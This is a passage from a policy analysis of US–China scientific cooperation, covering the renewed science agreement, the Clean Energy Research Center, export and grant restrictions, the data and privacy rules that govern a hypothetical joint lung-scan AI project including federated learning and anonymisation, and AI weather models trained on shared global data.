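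The critics' worries are also old. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (2024), a history from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, finds that the disputed issues have concerned policymakers since 1979, but that earlier leaders negotiated over them and did not think the agreement itself was controversial. That changed as China grew stronger. In Grieco's formula, k rose, and Washington was less willing to accept a gap in gains with a rival than it had been with a poor country.

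The South China Morning Post reports that the restrictions did not satisfy the opponents. The U.S. House had already passed a bill that would have required the secretary of state to justify any future renewal to Congress before it took effect.

### Little activity since the renewal

The renewed agreement has preserved a channel that the governments seem to use very little. Cohen noted press reports in April 2025 that the State Department would close the office responsible for science agreements. In the same year, Seligsohn and Kennedy wrote that government-to-government cooperation remained "highly constrained". They thought cuts to American research budgets were the largest threat to scientific progress.

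Even a favourable account lists few results. In an article that May on continuing scientific cooperation, CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described engineering forums, a seminar on science teaching, and a visit by Yale students to Beijing, but no new project between government agencies. The Soviet oceans agreement was in a similar position in 1982.

### The Clean Energy Research Center

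Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the Clean Energy Research Center, a network of laboratories and companies with no building of its own, in November 2009. Its first three fields were clean vehicles, cleaner use of coal (including carbon capture) and energy-efficient buildings. Both countries burned a great deal of coal, China had just overtaken the United States as the largest car market, and Chinese builders were putting up about half of the world's new floor space. A small improvement in any of these fields could save a lot of energy, and companies in both countries could sell the results.

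The governments chose these fields mainly for the size of the gains. The fields were commercially sensitive, since car makers and equipment suppliers in the two countries expected to compete. The center is therefore a better precedent for most commercial work on AI than a study of birth defects.

The center's budget was at least $150 million over five years, with half from each country. On the American side, universities and companies had to match the Energy Department's money. Each government paid only its own researchers, so legislators could not complain about financing a rival's laboratory. But every joint project needed two sets of officials to fund matching pieces of work at about the same time.

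In each field, a group of American institutions worked with a Chinese group. The University of Michigan led the American vehicle group, for example, and Tsinghua led the Chinese one. The coal groups also tested whether technology could move from China to the United States. The Chinese power company Huaneng and the American company Duke Energy studied how to fit Huaneng's carbon-capture process to one of Duke's power stations in Indiana. In 2014 and 2015 the governments agreed to continue the center for another five years and added research on water use in energy production and the efficiency of heavier trucks. More than 1,000 people took part over the decade, according to the Congressional Research Service.

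### How the partners divided their inventions

Companies worried that a partner would take their designs, so each pair of groups agreed on a technology management plan before sharing much work. Such a plan sorts intellectual property by where it came from. Suppose a Michigan battery company joins a project with a Chinese car maker. The company keeps the patents it already owns, and joining does not oblige it to license them. If its engineers invent a better cooling system by themselves during the project, the company owns that too. If engineers from both firms invent it together, both firms own it and negotiate how to use and license it.

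China's rules on importing technology complicated this arrangement because they gave any improvement to the party that made it. If the American company licensed its cooling system to the Chinese car maker, and the car maker's engineers improved it, the improvement belonged to the car maker, even though the science agreement called for equitable sharing. Cohen quotes a 2016 review by the US Government Accountability Office, in which American patent officials identified a potential conflict between the import rules and the agreement. The Ministry of Science and Technology could not resolve it because the State Council, which ranks above the ministry, had issued the import rules. The United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization in 2018, and China revised the rules in 2019.

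Cohen thinks the problem could return. The English text of the 2024 agreement makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese text uses a word for a lower level of rule. A Chinese ministry might therefore be able to change the terms on ownership without going to the State Council. Negotiators of an agreement on AI would need to check the translation carefully, especially where it uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

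In a 2014 article in *Energy Policy*, Joanna Lewis, a Georgetown University scholar of Chinese energy policy, saw the plans as an important step because they addressed ownership at the start and made participants more aware of their rights. But the partners produced little jointly owned intellectual property in the early years, and they did much of the research in parallel. Such a plan can make people comfortable joining a project without leading them to invent things together. The 2016 government review, which covered American–Chinese clean energy programmes more widely, found some results but recommended better monitoring of performance.

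Officials from both countries praised the center, and a former Chinese science minister called it a model project. Some American companies disagreed. They argued that the center focused on bringing new technologies to market without regard for the risk of sharing basic American know-how, and that this helped Chinese firms in areas such as electric cars. The claim that it helped Chinese firms is hard to support on the center's budget alone. Kennedy has estimated Chinese government support for electric vehicles at about $230 billion between 2009 and 2023, more than a thousand times what the two countries planned to spend on the center in its first five years.

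The companies' first claim is harder to dismiss. A technology management plan determines who owns an invention, but not what engineers learn from watching one another work. Ding found this kind of tacit knowledge very important in nuclear safety. Clean vehicles, one of the first fields the two governments chose, also became more sensitive. By the end of President Biden's term, 15 years after that choice, the United States was restricting Chinese technology in cars.

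### Rules that can stop a permitted project

Both governments' laws still apply to joint work under the science agreement. A project can be in a permitted field and still break a rule about equipment, money or the partner's employer. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Unlicensed transfers of controlled goods, software and technical knowledge | In force |
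| Wolf Amendment | Bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House science office | In force |
| Pentagon list | Ties between Pentagon-funded researchers and listed foreign institutions | In force; expanded in July 2026 |
| National Science Foundation ban | Foundation-funded work with listed institutions or their employees | Planned start 1 October 2026 |
| White House grants rule | Grant-funded collaboration with China and other listed countries | Blocked by Congress until 11 December |
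| Chinese technology export catalogue | Exports of prohibited or restricted technologies | In force |
| Chinese controls announced in October 2025 | Exports of additional rare-earth and battery products and technologies | Suspended |

The renewed agreement clearly covers research on how fine-particle pollution forms over cities. But an American chemist studying this with a Chinese colleague would still need a licence under US export controls to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to China. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese visitor in an American laboratory can also count as an export.

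The most important exemption is for fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national-security reasons. The two chemists can discuss their findings and publish them together without a licence. The exemption covers the knowledge the research produces, but not everything used in it. Sending a controlled sensor to China would still require a licence, as would sharing controlled software that the American already had. An AI project would quickly run into this limit, because the most advanced chips are controlled.

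The Wolf Amendment also applies to work funded by NASA. Since 2011 Congress has used spending laws to bar NASA from bilateral work with China unless a law authorises it or the agency certifies that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. NASA has occasionally qualified for an exception. In 2021 it exchanged orbital data with China to reduce the risk of spacecraft colliding at Mars, a small example of cooperation that started with a shared danger. Clare Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, cites an analysis that found that the effort of seeking exceptions discourages NASA's leaders from proposing even useful projects.

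The amendment's limits also apply to the White House science office, which leads the American side of the science agreement and would have to find good projects and stop bad ones. An assessment published by the USC U.S.-China Institute notes that such limits make it harder for the United States to manage the relationship.

### Rules tied to research grants

Most American academic scientists depend on grants, so a funding agency can end a collaboration that export law allows. The National Science Foundation announced in a letter dated 8 July 2026 that researchers it funds may not work with organisations on US restricted-party lists (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). The foundation had previously judged cases individually, according to Quaggin (2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

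Under the ban, a project's senior researchers may not hold a post at a listed institution, accept research money from one, or work with one of its employees on the funded project. Applicants must certify that they comply, and their universities must check partners before spending the grant funds. If the chemist's colleague works at Sichuan University, which is on an American restriction list, the two must stop their joint study of air pollution or find other funding.

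The chemist could look for a partner elsewhere, but the lists change. In mid-July the Chinese medical website DXY (2026) reported that it had not found Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang universities under their own names among the blocked universities. Nine days later the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list of institutions engaged in "problematic activities". China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) puts the new total at 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, and that some cut ties in response.

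These rules classify projects by partner and funding source, rather than by field as the science agreement does. The same rainfall study can be forbidden at one university and allowed at another. Governments that wanted to open a green lane would therefore have to name the field and also exempt it from the grant rules.

Hu Dingkun (2026), in a *Science and Technology Daily* commentary on the ban, argues that the foundation is using the lists for a purpose they were never meant to serve. One list controls exports, another keeps companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain, and a third keeps certain communications equipment out of the American market. None forbids joint papers, and export rules exempt published fundamental research. Hu is right about the purpose of the lists, but a funder can set conditions that go beyond export law. Hu also makes a more practical point, that researchers may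 start to avoid Chinese partners who are on no list. The foundation provides about a quarter of federal money for basic research at American universities, so many scientists have a reason to be careful.

The foundation intended the ban to take effect on 1 October 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The American Institute of Biological Sciences reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that the foundation later removed provisions from its draft guidance that rested only on a separate White House proposal. The foundation had announced its ban independently of that proposal, so this change would not necessarily remove the ban.

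That White House proposal goes further. It would ban spending federal grant money on collaboration with covered countries, whatever the subject and whichever university the partner works for. The Office of Management and Budget published it in May 2026, arguing in the Federal Register (2026) that grants should not support organisations that work with "our foreign adversaries". The ban would include multilateral work, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). The Wolf Amendment covers only bilateral work, so an American who can now join a large international project with Chinese members might lose the grant for it. A political appointee could allow exceptions.

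The proposal could also weaken the exemption from export controls. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argues that research may no longer legally count as fundamental if the scientist accepts a limit on foreign partners as a condition of a grant. The work would then lose its exemption, and the scientist might need licences even for exchanges with colleagues in friendly countries. The government could still write the final rule to avoid this, but universities would probably be cautious until it did.

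Scientists objected strongly. The *Washington Post* analysed 50,000 of nearly half a million public comments and found about 88 percent negative, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). Congress then temporarily blocked the rule in a spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026). The block lasts until 11 December. In mid-November Congress still had to decide whether to extend it, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026).

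Health agencies have added their own limits. Seligsohn and Kennedy report that the National Institutes of Health stopped its grant holders from passing money to foreign partners, and DXY says some must get approval before publishing with co-authors from foreign institutions. The effect on medical AI also depends on separate rules for health and genetic data.

### China's controls on technology leaving the country

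China also restricts exports of knowledge. Its commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In 2020 they added several kinds of AI to the technologies that require a licence, including technology for recommending content to individual users. This meant a foreign buyer of TikTok might need Beijing's permission to obtain its algorithm. They later added methods for processing rare earths and making battery materials.

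The rules apply to technology that leaves China through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation", which can include joint research. A Chinese partner in a successor to the Clean Energy Research Center might therefore need a licence to explain a battery process to American engineers, even if both governments had approved the project. American companies worried in 2009 about what they would give away in such work, and Chinese officials now have the same worry because China leads in batteries.

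In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths and batteries. The rules on rare-earth technology exempted basic scientific research and knowledge already in the public domain, much as American law does. After trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms. In September 2026 the two presidents endorsed extending the Kuala Lumpur terms. The suspensions make joint work on batteries easier for now, but research projects often last longer than such agreements.

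## Medical AI: what privacy and data law allow

Healthcare tops most lists of fields with little bearing on national security. The Track II delegates put it first among their green lanes in 2023. Their agreement, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, also listed "healthcare data (after anonymization)" among the data that should cross the border most easily. But the U.S. and Chinese governments now regulate patients' records partly as a security matter, and a good medical purpose often does not exempt the records from those rules.

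Suppose an American hospital and a Chinese one want to build a model that reads chest scans and flags likely lung cancers. The American hospital has scans of 12,000 patients and the Chinese hospital has scans of 15,000. The American hospital also has tumour genomes, the DNA sequences of the cancers, for 150 of its patients, which may help the model predict which drugs will work. The partners have a medical reason to work together, because a model trained in only one country could easily do worse in the other. Many Chinese women with lung cancer have never smoked, and scars from tuberculosis, which is more common in China, can look like tumours on a scan.

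### The American rule on bulk data

The main American obstacle is the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a rule that limits transactions giving China, Russia and four other countries access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. It sets a separate threshold for each type of data. Officials fear that foreign intelligence services could use the data to find soldiers or civil servants to blackmail, or to intimidate dissidents. The rule took effect in April 2025, except for some audit and reporting duties that began in October.

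| Type of data | Rule applies above | American data in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people | 150 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people | None |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people | None |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | None |
| Health data | 10,000 people | 12,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people | None |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people | None, if the hospital removes them |

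The scans and the genomes are both over their limits. Sending only 80 genomes with the scans would not help, because a mixed set has to meet the lowest threshold for any type of data in it. That would be 100 people, and the scans alone cover 12,000. The hospital also could not safely send half the scans this year and half the next. Although the count runs over 12 months, the rule forbids transactions designed to evade it.

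The Justice Department's thresholds apply even to data that a hospital has anonymised or encrypted. American medical privacy law, by contrast, lets a hospital share records fairly freely once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates and record numbers. Patients' consent makes no difference to the thresholds, because the department thinks many individual decisions to share data add up to a security risk that no individual can judge.

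### Unpaid research is outside the rule

The rule covers only commercial dealings, which the Department of Justice describes as those involving payment or "other valuable consideration". In one of its examples, an American researcher and a Chinese one exchange bulk genetic data for several months while writing a paper. Neither pays the other, so the rule does not apply. In the next example, a Chinese university gives an American researcher a grant and requires a copy of the data in return, which the rule prohibits.

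If each hospital paid its own staff, as each government did in the Clean Energy Research Center, the American hospital could therefore send all 12,000 scans and 150 genomes to Beijing without breaking this rule. A company that sold the same files could be prosecuted, though they would be equally useful to an intelligence service. The department mainly wanted to close the commercial market in personal data, and it left a large opening for academics. The Suzhou delegates wanted green lanes for companies, which benefit least from that opening.

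A company may not sell or license the scans to a Chinese partner. It may hire a Chinese contractor to process them, but only with safeguards. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) describes these safeguards as designed to keep the contractor from accessing the data, and an engineer who cannot see the scans can do little to improve a model that interprets them. A contract that gives a Chinese partner access to the genomes is banned even with the safeguards. Anderson and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violators can face up to 20 years in prison.

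One exemption covers work under the US–China science agreement, but the renewed agreement leaves out AI. Another covers parts of a 2013 protocol between the US and Chinese health ministries. This exemption fits medical AI better, although the ministries would probably have to adopt the pilot as their own project.

The Attorney General can also issue a general license, which permits a whole class of transactions. If the two governments wanted a pre-approved route for sharing medical scans, the United States could use a general license to open its side without a new law. Hospitals can also apply for a license for a single project, and the Justice Department aims to answer within 45 days.

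### Research funders and biotech restrictions

The Justice Department exempts work done under a federal grant, and gives the example of a hospital that hires a Chinese laboratory for federally funded genetic research. But grant recipients must also follow their funder's rules, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has barred academics from some of the work the exemption allows.

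Since 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) has barred institutions in China from the agency's controlled-access repositories, which scientists need permission to use. According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, the agency also ended projects already under way, and the ban covers a cancer statistics database that Chinese scientists used heavily. If the 150 tumour genomes are in one of these repositories, the Chinese hospital cannot have them, whether or not it pays for them.

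The hospital could not send tumour samples to China for sequencing instead. Since 24 October 2025, the NIH has prohibited sharing Americans' samples with China if it helped pay for them, even when no one could identify the donor. UCSF's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)* describes the exceptions as narrow. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) adds that the NIH expects scientists to consider the same risks with samples it paid for in the past.

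Universities may be more cautious than the law requires. In October 2026 the University of California, Los Angeles, told its staff that federal requirements prohibit sharing sensitive personal information with people or organisations associated with China, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026). That description would rule out even the unpaid exchange that the Justice Department gives as an example of what is allowed. Such caution is understandable in a university that depends on federal money, but it means the compliance office may block a lawful project.

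Restrictions on Chinese biotech firms affect the pilot less directly. Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. Once its bans take effect, federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and grant recipients may not use federal money to do so. The White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish a list of these companies. The law also covers biotech firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added the sequencing company BGI to that list in 2022. The American hospital could therefore share scans with a Chinese hospital but could not use a federal grant to pay BGI for sequencing.

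Separately from privacy and data law, the Treasury bans some American investment in Chinese AI. Its October 2026 proposal would expand the restrictions and extend them to biotech, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. An American company that wanted to buy a share in a Chinese firm that would sell the lung model would have to check the current bans and wait for the final text of the new ones.

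### Chinese rules on scans and genes

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classes medical information as sensitive. An organisation that relies on consent to send it abroad must ask each patient separately for permission. The law has no general exemption for research, so the Chinese hospital might have to contact thousands of people it scanned years ago.

The hospital must also pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, sign the government's standard contract with the foreign recipient, or obtain a certificate. Under thresholds that regulators relaxed in March 2024, an ordinary exporter needs the assessment if it sends sensitive information on more than 10,000 people abroad in a calendar year. For smaller numbers, it can choose the contract or the certificate. The 15,000 scans therefore need an assessment. So does any amount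 of data that the government has designated as "important" because a leak could harm national security or public health.

Later changes have mostly set out procedures. A regulation on network data took effect in January 2025, and detailed rules for the certificates followed in January 2026. China's commerce ministry has also extended its export controls on products. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that 40 more products in AI, biotech and solar power will require registration before export. A company selling the finished model abroad would therefore need to check the list.

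Genetic data come under a separate regulation on human genetic resources, which the National Health Commission has administered since 2024. The implementing rules of 2023 exclude medical images, so the regulation does not cover the Chinese scans. But if the Chinese hospital wanted to match the Americans by adding 150 tumour genomes, it would need approval for an international research project. It would also have to report the transfer and give the government a backup copy. Genomes from more than 500 people require a security review. Foreign organisations may not themselves collect or store Chinese genetic material in China.

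Both governments are stricter about genomes than about scans, and both happen to use 10,000 people as a threshold for health data. Otherwise their rules match poorly. Whether money changes hands is decisive under the American rule but irrelevant under the Chinese one. Anonymising data makes no difference under the American rule, whereas Chinese law does not treat properly anonymised data as personal information. A project can therefore fully comply with one country's rules and still be illegal in the other.

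### Three ways to run the pilot

The partners can choose how much to send across the border.

| Design | What crosses the border | American bulk data rule | Chinese export rules | What the partners lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Scans and genomes | Applies if the deal is commercial | Security assessment | Very little |
| Federated learning | Changes to the model | Unsettled; may apply if they reveal scans | Unsettled | Some accuracy, and sight of each other's scans |
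| Test results only | Counts and scores | Does not apply | No assessment needed | All joint training |

Pooling the data means putting all 27,000 patients' scans in one place. This would probably produce the best model and would certainly allow the best checks on it. If the model missed a tumour, doctors from both countries could look at the scan and find out whether the image was poor, the label was wrong or the model had failed.

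The rules still apply if the partners keep the data at home and let the other side log in. The Department of Justice refused to distinguish between viewing data and exporting them, even for secure research systems that block downloads. Chinese regulators also count remote access from abroad as an export. But the American rule depends on where people live, so a Chinese doctoral student in Boston generally counts as a U.S. person and can work with the scans, while a colleague in Beijing generally cannot.

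The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) confirms that the rule does not cover data coming from China, so pooling everything in the United States would solve the American half of the problem. But Chinese officials would have to send 15,000 patients' scans to a rival, and Chinese doctors might not be allowed to see the American scans. That gap in gains would be hard to accept even for a state with a modest k, Grieco's term for sensitivity to such gaps.

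### How federated learning works

Federated learning trains one model on data held in several places by exchanging model updates instead of the data. A group at Google led by Brendan McMahan described the standard method in 2017. For the lung model, it would go as follows:

1. A coordinator, perhaps a server in Singapore, sends both hospitals the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans, which changes the model's weights.
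3. Each hospital sends its new weights to the coordinator and keeps the scans.
4. The coordinator averages the two sets of weights, sends the result back, and starts another round.

The hospital with more patients has more influence on the average. If n is a hospital's number of patients and w is its value for one weight, with A for the American hospital and C for the Chinese one, the new value is

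w = (n_A w_A + n_C w_C) / (n_A + n_C).

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.56 at the American hospital and 0.47 at the Chinese one. The weighted average is (12,000 × 0.56 + 15,000 × 0.47) / 27,000 = 0.51. The coordinator does this for every weight, often many millions of them, and may repeat the cycle a hundred times or more.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the approach in *Advancing COVID-19 diagnosis with privacy-preserving collaboration in artificial intelligence*. They trained a model to recognise COVID-19, using 9,573 chest scans of 3,336 patients from 23 hospitals in China and the United Kingdom. The joint model did considerably better than any model trained at a single site. In China, it detected 97.3 percent of infections and correctly cleared 95.1 percent of uninfected patients. In the United Kingdom, it correctly cleared 94.2 percent of uninfected patients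 but detected only 73.0 percent of infections.

For every 1,000 infected patients, the model would miss 27 in China and 270 in the United Kingdom. Differences in scanners and patients may explain the gap, but a federated team has trouble checking this because nobody can compare the two countries' scans directly. The lung project should report results for each country separately, since one overall figure could hide a failure of this size. The study is otherwise encouraging, although the hospitals gathered their scans before China's privacy law took effect.

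### How updates can leak patient data

An update can reveal the scans that produced it. In the simplest case, a model multiplies the brightness of one pixel, x, by a weight and then adds a constant. When the model trains on a single scan, the constant changes in proportion to the model's error, and the weight changes in proportion to the error times x. Anyone who sees both changes can divide one by the other:

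x = (change in the weight) / (change in the constant).

If the weight changed by 0.16 and the constant by 0.20, the pixel's brightness was 0.8. Real models are much more complicated, so an attacker starts with an image of random noise, calculates the update it would cause, and adjusts the image until that update matches the real one. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used this method to recover some training images almost exactly. The attack works best when a hospital sends an update after training on only a few images, and becomes much harder after thousands because their effects mix together.

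A technique called secure aggregation is meant to help by showing the coordinator only the sum of all the updates, which hides each hospital's contribution when many take part. If there are only two hospitals, each can subtract its own part and recover the other's. The American hospital knows that the average is 0.51 and its own value was 0.56, so it can calculate that the Chinese value was (27,000 × 0.51 − 12,000 × 0.56) / 15,000 = 0.47. The method is more useful if several hospitals take part on each side, since a rival then learns only the national total.

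Engineers can instead limit how much any one patient's data can change the model and add random noise to the updates. This approach, differential privacy, gives a mathematical bound on what an attacker can learn. More noise improves privacy but makes the model less accurate, and accuracy is likely to fall most for rare tumours because few scans show them. The 150 genomes should stay out of the federated model because the Chinese hospital has no genomes to combine with them, and a model can easily memorise details of such a small group.

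The law on model updates is unsettled. The Department of Justice gives the example of an American company that trains a chatbot on bulk health data and licenses it to users in China. The license is prohibited if the company should know that the chatbot can reproduce those data, even if the company never sends the data directly. The same reasoning could apply to a commercial exchange of updates from which an engineer can reconstruct scans. China's privacy law does not mention model updates, so a careful hospital would ask the regulator first. The University of Pittsburgh notes that the NIH also restricts the use of its controlled data for generative AI models. That restriction would not ordinarily cover a model that only classifies scans.

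Federated learning also requires each side to trust work it cannot inspect. A partner could label scans carelessly, or deliberately train its copy of the model to ignore a certain kind of tumour, and averaging the copies would spread the fault to both hospitals. Bucknall and colleagues would count this as an opportunity for harm. The partners can reduce the danger by testing the model on scans from their own patients after every round and rejecting updates that make it worse.

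### Exchanging only test results

In the most cautious design, each hospital trains its own model instead of a joint one, tests it on its own patients by an agreed method, and sends the other side a short table of results. The partners would first have to agree on what counts as a cancer (for example, a biopsy result rather than a radiologist's opinion), the smallest tumour to include, and how long to follow patients whose scans seemed clear.

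Suppose each hospital tests its model on 200 patients with cancer. The American model detects cancer in 180 of them, or 90 percent, and the Chinese model in 172, or 86 percent. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the gap of 4 could easily be due to chance. Even a real gap might only mean that one hospital had harder cases. The partners could check this by running both models on the same public images, such as the 1,018 chest scans in an American collection called LIDC-IDRI. The American rule does not cover data that anyone can obtain from an open repository. Engineers would still need to check that neither model had been trained on those images.

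Sending the counts is legally simple. They don't describe individual patients, so they are neither bulk personal data in the United States nor personal information in China. China's 2024 rules also exempt data from academic cooperation that contain no personal or important information. Scientists can publish the results too, because American law protects publications, though not technical data, as informational materials (eCFR, *Information or informational materials*). The hospitals should therefore send counts instead of a file with one line per patient.

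The partners learn more if they exchange finished models and test them on each other's patient data, although a model can carry traces of its training data across the border. Zenk and colleagues reported a large trial of this method in their 2025 article on the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge. They sent programs that outline brain tumours to 32 institutions in several countries, and each institution ran them on its own images. The programs did well on average but failed badly on some kinds of data, which a single shared test set might never have shown.

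If the two hospitals exchange only results, neither model is trained on data from the other country's patients. Still, the work fits the 2025 National Committee on U.S.-China Relations agreement, in which the delegates favoured compatible test methods over uniform standards. It would also give the hospitals an agreed way to measure performance if they later tried to train a model together.

### Getting the model approved

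A model that works in both countries still needs approval from each country's regulator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that detects disease as a medical device. It treats most programs for reading lung scans as moderate-risk products, and their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. China's National Medical Products Administration has usually put programs that detect lung nodules in Class III, its highest-risk class, and requires clinical evidence. Both regulators accept evidence from abroad, but makers must show that the results apply to local patients.

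This is one reason to favour a joint project, since a company with evidence from both populations can answer that question twice. American law also makes it easier to share data for regulatory approval than for training. The Justice Department exempts de-identified data that a Chinese regulator requires, and a company may send them through a local agent if Chinese law requires one. The exemption does not cover hiring a Chinese firm merely to store and organise the files. Another exemption covers clinical investigations that support an application to the FDA. A trial of the finished lung model in both countries could therefore use data that the partners could not have exchanged commercially to build the model.

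A federated model can keep learning from new scans after approval, but each regulator approves a particular version. FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a company describe planned changes in advance and make them later without a new application, while China generally requires a new review for a significant change to the algorithm. The two hospitals could therefore end up using different versions of the model. Approval also does not settle who pays if the model misses a tumour.

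Both device regulators already belong to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which published ten principles for medical machine learning in January 2025. One is to keep test data separate from training data. For medical products, the two regulators could carry out the "AI model review" that the Suzhou delegates wanted, and they have experience judging when a mistake is dangerous.

### Does anonymisation solve the problem?

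The Suzhou delegates assumed that healthcare data would be safe to share once it was anonymised. That was reasonable in December 2023, but the executive order behind the American bulk data rule came two months later. For a commercial project in the United States with data above the rule's thresholds, anonymisation now matters legally only as a condition for certain exemptions, such as the one for device approval.

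Anonymisation has much more value in China, if the hospital can achieve it. Chinese law distinguishes de-identified data, which somebody could link back to a patient with extra information, from anonymised data, which nobody can. A hospital that replaces names with code numbers and keeps the key has only de-identified its scans, so all the export rules still apply.

The scans themselves may also identify people. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*, Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a model to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person. It was right about 96 percent of the time. An intelligence service that had one named X-ray of an official could use such a model to look for the official's other images in an anonymous collection and read the diagnoses attached to them. Three-dimensional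 scans contain more detail than X-rays, so they are unlikely to be safer.

Genomes are harder to anonymise, because a person's DNA is itself an identifier. Erlich and colleagues (2018) estimated that about 60 percent of searches for Americans of European descent in a large genealogy database would find a third cousin or closer relative, which is often enough to start tracing the person. A tumour's DNA contains most of the patient's inherited DNA along with the mutations that caused the cancer. A hospital could keep only the mutations, but the American definition of genomic data includes any subset of a person's genetic instructions.

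In 2025 the Track II delegates suggested exploring synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones. These could be useful for testing software or training staff. But the programs that generate them sometimes reproduce a real record from their training data almost exactly, so a hospital would have to check synthetic scans against the real ones before sending the synthetic scans.

Anonymisation is an inadequate basis for sharing data between rival governments, though it is still worth doing because it protects patients from careless staff and ordinary thieves. To pool the scans in a commercial project, the partners would need a license from the Justice Department and a security assessment in China, and officials in either country could refuse. Two hospitals can exchange test results now, without waiting for these approvals.

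## Weather forecasting: a field where rivals already share data

Weather services in rival countries send each other raw measurements several times a day, because every country needs measurements from most of the world to forecast more than a few days ahead. For example, a storm that reaches Alaska on Friday may have been near Japan on Tuesday, so American forecasters need Asian readings.

Rival states exchange weather data through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency with 193 member states and territories. The WMO set up its World Weather Watch in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, with main centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. Beijing became a main centre in 2017. AI has since changed how forecasters make predictions, but the AI models still depend on data from this exchange.

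### What members must share

WMO members approved the current rules as a single policy for data on weather, climate, water and oceans (WMO, 2021). Members "shall" provide core data free and without conditions on use. They "should" also provide recommended data, but may attach conditions, such as a licence that bars commercial use. Public researchers and teachers should get recommended data free for non-commercial work.

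Core weather data include readings from a basic global network, forecasts from designated centres, and whatever satellite data the operators have agreed to share. The basic network needs only one surface station roughly every 200 km, so a country of China's size (9.6 million square kilometres) could meet the standard with about 240. China has tens of thousands, but readings from denser regional networks are only recommended data.

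The division of data into two categories arose from a dispute over money. By the early 1990s some weather services were selling forecasts, and WMO's *Abridged Final Report of Twelfth Congress* refers to a working group on commercialisation. In 1995 the members compromised by sorting data into "essential" and "additional", which the 2021 policy replaced with "core" and "recommended", as WMO explains.

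The policy recognises each government's right to decide, under its own laws, how and to what extent it makes data available, so "shall" is less binding than it sounds. There is no penalty for withholding data. The policy warns that exchange cannot last without reciprocity, but a member that shared nothing could still download much of what the others publish. The rule works mainly because most weather services want to keep receiving data.

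### How AI forecasting grew on a shared record

A traditional forecast starts from the latest measurements and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of air movement. An AI model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. It needs a long, complete record to learn from, and the best one is public. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body based in England, makes this record, called ERA5, by feeding decades of observations into a modern physics model, which fills the gaps between them. ERA5 gives the weather for every hour since 1940 on a global grid with points about 25 km apart.

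The Chinese company Huawei trained its Pangu-Weather model on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a European weather record that relies partly on American satellites, and published the results in 2023. Huawei downloaded the data without needing a weather service or an agreement with a foreign government. Google's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora, Fudan University's FuXi and ECMWF's own AI model were also trained on ERA5, according to *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026).

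In training, engineers might give the model the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every grid point for noon on 1 March 1995. The model then produces a forecast for noon on 2 March. A program compares this forecast with the recorded weather, squares the error at each point, and adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the average squared error would have been smaller. It repeats this for a huge number of dates. To forecast a week ahead, the trained model makes seven one-day forecasts in a row, starting each from the result of the one before. The week's forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

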